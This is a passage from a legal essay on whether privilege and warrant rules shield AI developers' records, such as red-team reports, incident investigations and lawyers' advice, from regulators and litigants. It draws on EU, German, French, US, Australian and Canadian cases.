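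The Court of Justice held that Article 7 protects both the content of legal advice and the fact that the client sought it. The notice told other advisers that the client had consulted this lawyer, and they would then have to give the lawyer's name to the tax authorities. A law may limit this right if it respects the right's essence and is necessary and proportionate. The notice respected that essence, because the lawyer did not have to reveal the advice. But it was not strictly necessary, because the other advisers already had their own duty to report, so the Court held that the requirement breached privilege.

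The second case began when the Spanish tax authority asked Luxembourg for information about a law firm's work for a Spanish company that was buying a business. The firm refused to hand over its file, and according to eucrim's *ECJ Strengthens Legal Professional Privilege in the Exchange of Tax Information*, Luxembourg's tax office fined it. Luxembourg law protected lawyers' tax advice only if the client risked prosecution. The firm said its work was on company law, not tax.

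The judgment, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency summarises in *CJEU Case C-432/23 / Judgment* (2024), went further than *Orde*. The court held that a lawyer's advice has the strengthened protection "whatever the area of law to which it relates". Luxembourg had infringed the essence of the right by removing that protection from almost all tax advice. No competing interest could justify such an infringement.

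### Whether *Akzo* fits with the Charter

The Charter cases are hard to reconcile with the first condition in *AM & S*. They protect legal advice whether or not the client is defending itself, while the Commission's competition staff still describe privilege in terms of investigations. Van Bael & Bellis (2025), a law firm, objects that this description implicitly excludes legal advice and so conflicts with *Orde*. The firm seems right, because the Charter binds the Commission as well as the member states, and it would be odd for legal advice to have less protection from the Commission than from Luxembourg's tax authorities.

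The exclusion of in-house lawyers is more secure. In *Akzo* the Court discussed the Charter's provisions on equality and the rights of defence but not Article 7, so it has not directly rejected a claim based on that article. But in *Orde* it justified the protection by the lawyer's role in a democratic society, and cited *AM & S* for the importance of independent advice, which is also the basis for *Akzo*.

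A 2024 ruling gives in-house lawyers a possible argument for protection. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Combating aggressive tax planning*, the judges limited *Orde* to lawyers covered by a directive on practising permanently in another member state. *Orde* does not cover other professionals, even if national law lets them represent clients in court. The directive allows lawyers to work as company employees where the host country permits it, so a member of the Dutch bar like Mr S. could argue that he is a lawyer in the Charter's sense.

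The directive covers only people who hold a member state's professional title, so it excludes American lawyers with no European qualification, whether they work in-house or as outside counsel. The Charter therefore probably gives a US developer that relies on American counsel little protection beyond the ordinary respect for private communications.

New legislation could settle the matter, but it is some way off. The Commission is reviewing Regulation 1/2003, which governs its competition investigations, and companies have asked it to extend privilege to in-house lawyers. According to Arthur Cox's *EU competition law investigations* (2025), Commission staff concluded in a policy brief published on 10 November 2025 that neither EU law nor the Commission's enforcement policy justified the change. Freshfields' *Between Akzo and the Charter* notes that the brief is not the Commission's official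 position but carries significant weight.

The Commission had planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026*. After a conference in June 2026, Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a draft was expected in the first half of 2027. Speakers at the conference discussed new powers to preserve digital evidence and interview individuals. The staff brief suggests that the draft will not change the rule in *Akzo*.

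### The Volkswagen files

National authorities apply their own privilege rules in their own investigations, as *Akzo* allows. In Ireland, for example, in-house advice can be privileged in a national competition inquiry, though the Commission could obtain the same advice in its own investigation. German law protects outside lawyers' communications, but a 2018 Constitutional Court decision showed that this can give little protection to a company that is not itself the suspect.

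In September 2015 American authorities accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests on its diesel cars. Volkswagen hired Jones Day, an American law firm, to investigate internally and represent it before the US authorities. The firm's lawyers reviewed many documents and interviewed employees, including at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States.

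Prosecutors in Munich were meanwhile investigating suspected fraud over Audi's three-litre diesel engines. In March 2017 they searched Jones Day's Munich office under a court order and took 185 binders and folders and a large amount of electronic data. Volkswagen, Jones Day and some of its lawyers complained to the Constitutional Court. That July the judges ordered the prosecutors not to read the material while the case was pending.

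In June 2018 the Constitutional Court refused to take up the complaints, which freed the prosecutors to use the files. It accepted the lower courts' reading of the code of criminal procedure, under which the ban on seizing a lawyer's files protects the relationship between a lawyer and an accused client. Volkswagen was the client, but the Munich investigation was about Audi. A company does not gain the position of an accused merely because it fears an investigation and hires lawyers to prepare for one. Another section of the code protects lawyers almost absolutely from investigative measures, but the lower courts had held that it did not apply to seizures, and the Constitutional Court accepted that reading too.

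The judges' main policy reason was that if the ban covered everyone who had ever hired a lawyer, people could abuse it by storing incriminating papers at a law firm. That concern is reasonable for papers that already existed, but weaker for the lawyers' own interview notes, which exist only because Volkswagen wanted advice and which *Upjohn* would have protected in the United States.

Jones Day's own claim also failed. The Court held that the firm could not rely on the constitutional rights it invoked because it was based outside the EU. The individual lawyers' claims failed because the office belonged to the firm, so the search had not infringed their own rights to it.

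The ruling holds only that the constitution permits German courts to read the code so narrowly, not that they must. The Charter cases came later and might not have changed the result, because the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, and this was a German fraud investigation. The Convention does apply, but *Niemietz* concerned the conduct of one search and does not rule out others.

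The danger for Fennick is a German investigation of its subsidiary when the American parent hired the lawyers. As the Munich courts read the law, investigators could seize the lawyers' files even if every lawyer were German and independent.

### The French reform

In 1982 the French government opposed any protection for in-house legal advice, but France has since moved towards protecting it. Parliament first tried in 2023, as part of a larger justice bill. According to the Sénat, France's upper house, the constitutional court struck those provisions down that November on the procedural ground that they did not belong in the bill. Parliament passed a separate law in January 2026, and more than 60 members of the lower house challenged it. The constitutional court upheld the law on 18 February, subject to two binding points of interpretation, and it was published a week later.

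The French law covers written opinions or advice based on a rule of law. The lawyer who writes them must have a master's degree in law or an equivalent, and training in ethics. According to *Confidentialité des consultations des juristes d'entreprise*, an infographic from AFJE, the French association of company lawyers, the opinion must be addressed to the company's or group's management and carry a specific label. Fraudulently applying the label is a crime.

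An opinion that qualifies cannot be seized, and its disclosure cannot be compelled, in civil, commercial or administrative matters, including by foreign administrative authorities. The constitutional court explains in its press release that the protection does not apply in criminal or tax matters and does not limit the EU's own inspection powers (Conseil constitutionnel, 2026).

The law also lets regulators contest this confidentiality. During an inspection, the authority can have a court officer take the disputed document, then ask a judge to lift its confidentiality. The judge can do so if the document does not meet the conditions for confidentiality, or if its purpose was to help or encourage the company to break the rules. The constitutional court's first point extends this procedure to written demands for documents. Its second point lets a judge in a civil or commercial case lift confidentiality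 when the opinion was meant to facilitate fraud.

SAF's *Legal privilege* (2026), a statement by a French lawyers' union, calls the law a new secret that benefits companies, which can use it against employees in labour disputes as well as against regulators. The constitutional court answered that authorities can still obtain every other document that reveals a breach, including management decisions and contracts. That answer works if managers write down what they decided and why, but it reassures employees less if the only candid account of a problem is in the lawyer's opinion.

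The reform was not fully in place by mid-2026, when the AFJE was still waiting for the implementing decrees. Mondaq's *France introduces confidentiality protection for legal opinions prepared by in-house lawyers* adds that the government had not yet listed the qualifications it would treat as equivalent to a French master's degree, which matters to companies whose lawyers trained in America.

If Fennick had a Paris office, a qualified in-house lawyer there could write its managers a confidential opinion on whether to report the clinic break-in. A French regulator could not normally demand that opinion, but a French prosecutor or the European Commission could. The engineer's email would not be protected even from the regulator, because the law covers the lawyer's opinion but not the question that prompted it.

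## Safety tests and investigations run through lawyers

Of Fennick's five records, the consultant's report on the clinic break-in is the hardest to withhold, even though Fennick's counsel commissioned it. Companies have run security investigations through lawyers for years, and some lawyers now recommend doing the same for red-teaming. To decide whether such a report is privileged, judges look at why the company wanted the work done, not just at whether a lawyer signed the contract. They have mostly rejected privilege claims where the company needed the work anyway.

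### Why companies hire experts through lawyers

Advice privilege normally covers only communications between lawyer and client, but American courts make an exception for some experts who help the lawyer. The exception comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court compared an accountant working for a tax lawyer to an interpreter the lawyer needs to understand the client. The National Association of Attorneys General describes the doctrine as protecting communications with outside experts who help a lawyer give legal advice. A security consultant who explains server logs to a lawyer fits the comparison well. The comparison is weaker for a consultant who looks for facts that neither lawyer nor client knew, so companies usually claim work-product protection for that consultant's report too.

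*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommends that a developer's outside counsel hire and direct the testers, under an engagement letter stating that the purpose is legal advice. Counsel should then record how the findings informed that advice, and only employees who deal with the legal risks should see the results.

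Companies have legitimate reasons to run safety tests and investigations through lawyers. After the Australian telephone company Optus announced a data breach in September 2022, two law firms said within a week that they were looking into class actions, and two regulators opened investigations within three weeks. A general counsel in that position needs to know what happened before the company says anything to anyone. The reasons are similar for red-teaming, which, done properly, produces extensive records that a plaintiff will search for proof that the developer knew of a flaw. Eichen and colleagues worry that this discourages companies from writing their findings down. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that lobbies on litigation rules, argues more generally in *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege* that companies cannot assess their legal risks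 candidly unless privilege is predictable.

Other reasons are less respectable. The Ontario Bar Association's *Navigating the Boundaries of Legal Privilege* notes that companies claim privilege over breach records partly because the details can lead to scrutiny of their decisions, damage to their reputation and liability. Courts do not rely on the engagement letter because its wording is the same whatever the company's reason.

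### "The" primary purpose or "a" significant purpose

A report that serves both a legal and a business purpose is called a dual-purpose document. American courts use three different tests to decide whether such a document is privileged, and the choice of test can determine the outcome of the case.

The most generous test for advice privilege comes from a case about the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR). Harry Barko, a former employee, alleged that the company had overcharged the US government for work in Iraq, and he asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Righting the Ship*, the judge saw the inquiry as a compliance investigation, carried out because contracting regulations and KBR's own policy called for one. He asked whether KBR would have made the communications even if it had not wanted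 legal advice, and decided that it would.

In June 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the order aside. WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege* quotes the new standard, under which it is enough that legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds Protection of Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigations* adds that privilege can apply even if a statute, a regulation or company policy required the investigation. The judges thought it was often impossible to find the one true purpose of a document written for two overlapping reasons.

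The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so most of the large American AI developers, ruled on documents with both legal and non-legal purposes in *In re Grand Jury* (2021, amended 2022). During a criminal investigation of a company's owner, the company and a law firm had withheld papers that mixed legal advice with tax help. They asked the court to borrow the "because of" test from work-product law, which protects a document if its author created it because of expected litigation and would not otherwise have created it in substantially similar form. Litigation need not be the main motive.

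The Ninth Circuit's judges refused to apply the broad causal test for work-product protection to advice privilege. That test suits work-product protection, which exists to stop one side's lawyers from using the other side's preparation. Advice privilege exists to encourage candid talk about any legal matter, and the common law has always tied it to the purpose of the conversation. The judges also feared that a looser test would lead companies "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision". Courts in the Ninth Circuit therefore ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of the communication.

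The judges left open whether the test should require "the" primary purpose or only "a" primary purpose, as in *Kellogg*. They saw merit in the *Kellogg* version but thought it would change the result only in close cases, where the legal and non-legal purposes are equally significant. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question, heard argument in January 2023 and dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it.

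Close cases may be more common in AI safety than in tax. Suppose Fennick's counsel requests a test of whether a new model will help people break into networks, because she must advise on liability, and the head of engineering wants the same test to fix the model. If the two motives are about equal, the report is probably privileged in Washington. It may not be in San Francisco, because the company has the burden of proof and equal motives do not meet it. The work-product claim is weak in both cities, because the engineers would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit.

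### Data-breach reports

No court had ruled on whether privilege covers red-teaming when Eichen and colleagues wrote. The closest precedents are disputes over data breach reports, where technical experts also examine a company's systems for partly legal reasons. Companies have lost most of these disputes.

Capital One, an American bank, lost the data of more than 100 million people to a hacker in 2019. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to security incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same terms, except that Mandiant would now work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant gave its report to the lawyers, who passed it to the bank's legal department and board. The report also reached about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia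 ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

The retailer Target had fared better in 2015. It ran two investigations of a data breach at once, one for ordinary business purposes and one directed by its lawyers, and the court protected the second from disclosure. Careful companies adopted this model, and Eichen and colleagues recommend it for red-teaming, with separate teams and vendors.

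The law firm Clark Hill claimed to have done the same. Its client Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, sued after hackers published his files. The firm said that its usual security vendor had investigated for business reasons while a second company, Duff & Phelps, reported to its outside lawyers. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington saw little evidence that the business investigation had produced any findings. The Duff & Phelps report appeared to be the only full account of the breach, and the firm had shared it with its own IT staff and the FBI. It also contained detailed advice on improving security. The judge ruled that neither work-product protection nor attorney-client privilege covered the report, despite the D.C. Circuit's earlier decision in *Kellogg*.

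Optus prepared its privilege claim more carefully but still lost in the Federal Court of Australia's *Singtel Optus Pty Ltd v Robertson* (2024). The breach exposed the data of up to 9.5 million customers. The general counsel, Nicholas Kusalic, hired the law firm Ashurst the day after he learned of it, and decided early on that he needed a confidential forensic investigation. Ashurst engaged the consultancy Deloitte and gave its team a written protocol on privilege. Ashurst or Optus's legal department attended every interview. In July 2023, Deloitte delivered its report only to Kusalic and Ashurst.

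Other people at Optus had weakened the privilege claim before Ashurst signed the engagement letter. On 3 October 2022, 18 days before the letter, the company announced in a press release that it was appointing Deloitte to review the attack and its security systems. The board then approved a review of the causes, Optus's management of cyber risk and its response, in a resolution that did not mention legal advice. The chief executive, who had recommended the review, gave no evidence. The trial judge accepted that Kusalic wanted the report for legal advice, but found that Optus had several purposes and had not proved that the legal one was dominant.

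Three appeal judges refused Optus permission to appeal in May 2024. In the passage that the law firm Maurice Blackburn quotes, they said that Kusalic's purpose was only part of the evidence about the company's purpose. That seems logical, but it is awkward for companies because the lawyer is usually the only person thinking about privilege in the first week after an incident.

The following year, the health insurer Medibank had mixed results with its privilege claims in a class action. According to Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025), the court rejected its claim over three wide-ranging Deloitte reports, again because they had several purposes. Medibank sought leave to appeal.

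In Canada a regulator was the one asking. LifeLabs, which runs medical laboratories, paid attackers in 2019 for the return of data on millions of patients. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and British Columbia investigated, and LifeLabs claimed privilege over five sets of documents, which the Ontario Divisional Court's *LifeLabs LP v Information and Privacy Commr Ontario* (2024) lists:

- a security firm's report on how the attack happened;
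- another firm's emails with the attackers;
- LifeLabs' own analysis of whose data the attackers had taken;
- its written answers to the commissioners' questions, which it had sent through its lawyers;
- a Deloitte report that it had submitted to the commissioners as part of its case.

The commissioners rejected all of LifeLabs' privilege claims in June 2020, and the court agreed in April 2024. Some of the claims were weak, because LifeLabs had prepared the data analysis to notify patients, as Ontario's health privacy law required, and had submitted the last two documents to the regulators itself. The claim over the security report was stronger, but LifeLabs had used its regular security firm, as Capital One had. The law firm McCague Borlack warns that using the same firm before and after a breach puts privilege at risk. The commissioners wanted to publish facts in the documents that were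 also available from other sources, not the documents themselves.

The commissioners had ordered LifeLabs to produce the consultants' reports and read them before ruling on privilege, which the Supreme Court had refused to let the federal Privacy Commissioner do in *Blood Tribe*. LifeLabs did not argue this point in court, objecting instead that the two commissioners had decided together. The privilege claim still delayed the investigation report, which the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (2024) published in November 2024, more than four years after finishing it, once the Court of Appeal had refused to hear the case.

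The best recent result for companies is *In re FirstEnergy Corp.*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, decided in October 2025. In July 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of Ohio's lower house over an alleged bribery scheme. The complaint referred to an unnamed company that was widely taken to be FirstEnergy, an electricity utility, according to Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025). FirstEnergy received subpoenas, and lawyers for the company and its board carried out two internal investigations. Shareholders who were suing asked for the results.

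The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand over everything it had withheld. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp Mandamus Decision*, he reasoned that "employment decisions and business concerns" had driven the investigations. The appeals court disagreed, saying that privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it later does with the advice. FirstEnergy had also shared some conclusions with its auditor. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) reports that this did not waive its protections, because the auditor received no legal advice and was not an adversary.

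FirstEnergy's lawyers investigated a legal question, whether people at the company had broken the law. The company would have had much less reason to pay for that work if it had not expected a prosecution or lawsuit. Mandiant and Deloitte investigated how an intruder got in, which any company needs to know after a breach. This difference explains the results better than how carefully each company handled its paperwork. It also fits *Kellogg*, which was about alleged fraud.

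### Red-team records

Most red-teaming is like Mandiant's work in that it aims to find out what the model will do and how to stop it. Eichen and colleagues nevertheless think a court would probably protect tests that counsel directs to advise on compliance with particular laws, provided that the company handles the results properly. Their examples are persuasive. A lawyer might want outputs that resemble copyrighted text, to judge whether they infringe, or might test a recruitment tool for bias against legally protected groups. They concede that tests of a model's general performance are harder to protect, and that adding a lawyer to routine tests may weaken the claim to privilege.

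Safety testing before release is close to routine. Leading developers have published policies committing them to it, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document it. The effect of such a requirement on privilege depends on the legal test. Under *Kellogg*, the requirement does not matter as long as getting legal advice was also a significant purpose of the testing. It makes work-product protection very hard to claim, since a developer that must test cannot easily say that it would not have tested but for a lawsuit. Under the dominant-purpose test in England, Australia and Canada, the developer would have to show that it tested more to meet its lawyers' needs than to comply with the statute. The nearest example is LifeLabs' unsuccessful claim of privilege over its analysis for notifying patients.

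A developer's own policy can also weaken its claim to privilege. Capital One's standing contract with Mandiant was evidence that the bank would have commissioned the work even without the prospect of litigation. A published promise to red-team every model before release would likewise be evidence that the developer would have run the tests anyway. Even if the developer amended the promise so that its legal department ran the tests, it would still be testing because of the promise.

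The ruling closest to AI safety research came in August 2026. Four states were suing Meta in California over the effects of Instagram and Facebook on teenagers, and they wanted a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, to testify that in-house lawyers had pressed him to change his findings on virtual reality. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block all of the testimony and said she would consider each conversation separately. She regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not protected, and rejected any privilege claim over what a lawyer "with a business hat on" told him. She did protect one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. Her remarks from the bench during trial have less weight than a written opinion, but they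 are a fair guide to how she would treat a lawyer's edits to a red-team report.

Fennick's transcript therefore stays outside privilege even if the company moves its red team into the legal department. If an outside lawyer hired different testers to find out whether Fennick would be liable for a particular kind of break-in, their report would have a reasonable chance of being privileged in the United States. The privilege claim for the consultant's report on the clinic falls in between, and it is stronger if an ordinary engineering report on the break-in also exists.

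The advice on preserving privilege works against safety. Eichen and colleagues recommend restricting the findings to employees who deal with the legal risks, and say the safest way to keep privilege is to show regulators and the public nothing. But the engineers who could repair the model need those findings, and other developers' models may have the same flaw. In *Clark Hill* the judge counted the IT staff's access to the report against the firm, which gives companies a reason to keep safety reports from the people who could use them. The rule in *FirstEnergy*, where later business use did not affect privilege, is better on this point. It would be better still if developers also had to keep a full engineering record that they could not withhold, like the one Target kept.

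### OpenAI's deleted book data

OpenAI has already fought in court over its lawyers' part in a decision to delete training data. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Authors who later sued wanted to know why. In March 2024 OpenAI's outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".

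When the authors pursued the point, OpenAI said that its lawyers had taken part in the decision and that the reasons were privileged. It tried to withdraw the letter and replace it with a version that left out the reason. At a deposition in July 2025, its lawyers told a witness not to answer even questions about non-privileged facts. That November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held that OpenAI had waived privilege by giving a reason and then shifting its position, and by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully.

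District Judge Sidney Stein reversed her on 6 February 2026. He held that the explanation about non-use revealed no legal advice, so giving it could not waive privilege. He called the later claim that no non-privileged reasons existed "inartful" and the instruction to the witness improper, but did not think they justified removing the privilege. He also held that OpenAI did not put its state of mind in issue merely by denying wilfulness. It would have done so by arguing that it had believed its conduct was lawful, which it had promised not to do.

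The promise may prove expensive, because a finding of wilful infringement can raise damages to $150,000 for each work, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, calls the ruling reassuring for AI companies. Under the ruling, a developer can explain that it shelved a safety test because the test was unreliable and still keep its lawyers' emails confidential. It probably couldn't keep them confidential if it argued that it had honestly believed the law allowed it to shelve the test.

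Employees who take legal questions to a chatbot have less protection. That same month, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were neither privileged nor work product, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant was not acting on his lawyers' instructions (Crowell & Moring, *Federal Court Rules Some AI Chats Are Not Protected by Legal Privilege*, 2026).

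### Excessive claims and how courts check them

A company initially decides which of its records are privileged, and it has a strong incentive to claim privilege broadly. Two disputes give some idea of how broadly companies do so.

In Epic Games's lawsuit against Apple over the App Store, the court ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Epic said Apple was evading the order, and the court demanded documents showing how Apple had chosen its response. Apple withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged. After challenges, it reviewed them again and withdrew about 42% of its privilege claims. In April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had used the claims to cause delay and ordered it to pay Epic's legal costs on the issue.

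The other measurement comes from Australia, where the tax office was examining the affairs of the meat company JBS. JBS's adviser, PwC, employs both lawyers and accountants, and the tax office disputed privilege claims over about 15,500 documents. In 2022 a Federal Court judge ruled on a sample of 116 and found 61 not privileged, 49 privileged and six partly privileged.

Both figures come from disputes where the other side already suspected abuse, not from a random sample of companies' privilege claims, so neither is an average. They do show that roughly half the claims in a large batch can be wrong even when sophisticated lawyers made them.

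The ordinary check is the privilege log, a list that describes each withheld document well enough for the opponent to judge the claim, without revealing the document's contents. Companies often write vague ones. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), for example, a magistrate judge gave Apple 21 days to serve a proper log covering every redacted document, unless the parties asked for a special master, an outside lawyer who would supervise the exchange of documents. A company can also lose the privilege because of a bad log, as a New York court held in 2014 in a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Australia, the tax, competition and securities regulators now require evidence beyond a list before they accept a claim, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2023).

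A privilege log's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it, so the surest check is for a judge to read the documents in private (*in camera* review, in American usage). An opponent who suspects wrongdoing needs to show relatively little to get this review. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, authors sued over the use of their books to train AI. The judge agreed to a private review, which required only a factual basis for a reasonable person's good-faith belief that the documents might reveal evidence of a crime or fraud. Because reading takes time, judges often review only a sample, as Judge Wang did with OpenAI's messages.

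The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a wrong. A client who asks a lawyer whether a plan is legal, or who confesses to something already done, keeps the privilege. The party seeking the documents does not have to prove the crime. Federal courts in New York require it to show probable cause to believe that the communication itself furthered a crime or fraud and that someone intended it to do so.

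Many attempts to use the crime-fraud exception fail because the communication came after the alleged wrong. Judge Wang found that the exception did not apply to OpenAI's discussions in 2022 because the alleged crime, downloading the books, was over by then, and Judge Stein agreed. In *Kadrey*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused for the same reason to apply the exception to a Meta document.

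### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

A court applied the exception against Meta in October 2025, in a dispute over internal safety research. The District of Columbia was suing Meta under its consumer protection law, alleging that Meta's platforms harmed teenagers. Meta handed over four sets of messages between its researchers, then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams read all four sets in private (*District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Superior Court of the District of Columbia).

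The messages date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of related lawsuits in California. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta's knowledge of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators might use them. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms. The last was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Judge Williams noted that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their work.

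She rejected most of the District's arguments. She found Meta's log inadequate, but she had read the documents and was willing to assume that they were privileged. She also found that Meta had not waived privilege when an executive publicly denied that it buried research, because he had not disclosed legal advice. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. Under District law the exception also covers misconduct that is fundamentally inconsistent with the adversary system, even if it is neither a crime nor a fraud, and she held that Meta's alleged conduct qualified. She stressed that she had not decided whether Meta actually did what was alleged. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

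Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in the California litigation, read the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains his reasoning. Judge Kang agreed that advice to destroy or irreversibly alter evidence deserves no protection once a lawsuit is foreseeable. But Meta had kept versions of the study and the slides from both before and after the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to produce them and let it withhold the lawyers' messages, because the plaintiffs could compare the versions and see what had changed. He said the basis for his ruling would be gone if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

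The disagreement is partly about law, since Judge Kang applied the Ninth Circuit's differently worded version of the exception. Meta, supported by business groups, asked the District's highest court to overturn Judge Williams's order. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court refused in July 2026. The court considered only whether the record clearly and indisputably ruled out her conclusion, so it did not fully endorse her view of the exception.

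The business groups have a real concern. Lawyers routinely edit drafts, often for good reasons, such as removing a sentence that claims more than the data show. If every such edit during a lawsuit risked exposing the lawyer's advice, researchers and lawyers would talk less, and the drafts would not obviously improve. Judge Kang's order avoids this by giving investigators the original findings while keeping the advice private, and it does not require anyone to prove fraud. Judge Gonzalez Rogers described a similar solution at the August hearing, saying that a researcher who rewrites a report because of a lawyer's privileged advice can still testify about what the original contained.

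The solution works only if a draft exists and the company keeps it. If Fennick's counsel had told the red team to delete the paragraph about hospital scheduling, an investigator with both versions would see what was missing. But if counsel had told the team not to test the model on hospital systems at all, there would be no earlier version to compare, and the only record of the decision might be the lawyer's message.

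## When a regulator in the United States needs a warrant

Fennick cannot use privilege to withhold its red-team transcript or its researchers' chat, but a regulator might still need a judge's approval to get them. In the United States, that depends mainly on how the regulator seeks them. The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant before inspectors enter business premises against the owner's wishes. A subpoena for the same files does not require a warrant.

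### Entering with a warrant

Before 1967 the Supreme Court let officials carry out routine inspections without a warrant if they acted reasonably. San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara, who was living in part of a building not permitted for residential use, for repeatedly refusing to admit a housing inspector who had no warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Court held that the Constitution protected his refusal. As the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals decision about dog kennels, recounts, the Court reasoned that without a warrant an occupant cannot tell whether the law calls for the inspection, how far the inspector may look, or whether the inspector has authority to be there. In the companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a warehouse owner who had turned away a fire inspector.

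The Court also made these warrants easier to get than criminal ones. An inspector can get one by showing that the inspection follows reasonable standards set by a legislature or agency, without evidence that the particular business has done anything wrong. The standards can rest on factors as general as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) extended the rule to workplace safety. A federal inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm and said nobody had complained about it. The manager refused. The government argued that warrants would remove the element of surprise and add little protection. The Court replied that most businesses consent, and that an inspector can get a warrant without telling the owner. It also thought warrants would add real protection, because the statute let officers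 in the field decide whom to search and when, while a judge would check that the statute authorised the inspection and that the agency had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

If Congress created an inspectorate for AI developers, an inspector would first ask Fennick for access and would apply to a judge only if Fennick refused. Fennick would probably not be present for the application. The inspector would show the judge either a specific reason for the visit, such as the clinic break-in, or that Fennick was due for a visit under a schedule.

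Three justices dissented in *Barlow's*. According to Justia, they objected that issuing warrants on so little evidence diluted the Constitution's warrant clause, and they would have asked only whether the inspection was reasonable. The dissenters were right that the judge does little to screen out innocent businesses. But the warrant sets limits before the inspector starts copying records, and those limits matter more to a company that keeps all its work on servers than to a plumbing firm.

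### When an inspection becomes a criminal search

A regulator cannot use the lower standard for administrative warrants to gather evidence for a prosecution, as the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Tyler*, an arson case. A recent ruling in Texas applied this limit strictly. In May 2025 the US government applied for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business and seize anyone without lawful immigration status. It also wanted to investigate whether the business made a practice of hiring unauthorised workers. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused the application, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

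An appeals court had approved a similar warrant in 1981, when employers faced no penalty for hiring people who could not legally work. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Judge Edison held that these penalties made the proposed search "inherently criminal", so the government needed a criminal warrant. He also found the application far too broad, because it covered anyone anywhere on the premises whom agents believed to be working illegally. He wondered whether the government had chosen an administrative warrant to avoid describing its targets precisely. He added that officials cannot use such a warrant to seize people. In June he refused a second application.

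A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and Judge Edison's main reason goes too far if taken literally. Judges issue administrative warrants under many safety statutes that carry criminal penalties for the worst violations, including the one in *Barlow's*. The ruling is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the government was already investigating a possible offence by this employer. An annual check of Fennick's test logs would be an ordinary inspection. But if officials believed that Fennick had lied in an incident report and wanted its servers as evidence, Fennick could argue that they needed a criminal warrant.

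### Entering without a warrant

Inspectors may enter some businesses without a warrant because the government regulates those industries so closely that owners cannot expect much privacy. The Supreme Court has recognised four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It reasoned that people who enter these trades accept inspection as part of the business. In the gun case, *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court also stressed the need for surprise, because a dealer can hide an illegal rifle more quickly than a landlord can conceal bad wiring.

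The current test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard whose owner had neither the required licence nor the required records, and they found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable only if:

- a substantial government interest lies behind the regulation;
- warrantless inspections are necessary to serve that interest;
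- the statute makes inspections certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

New York's law passed the test for inspections without a warrant. Stolen parts move through junkyards quickly, so officers needed to arrive unannounced, and the law limited them to business hours and to vehicles, parts and related records.

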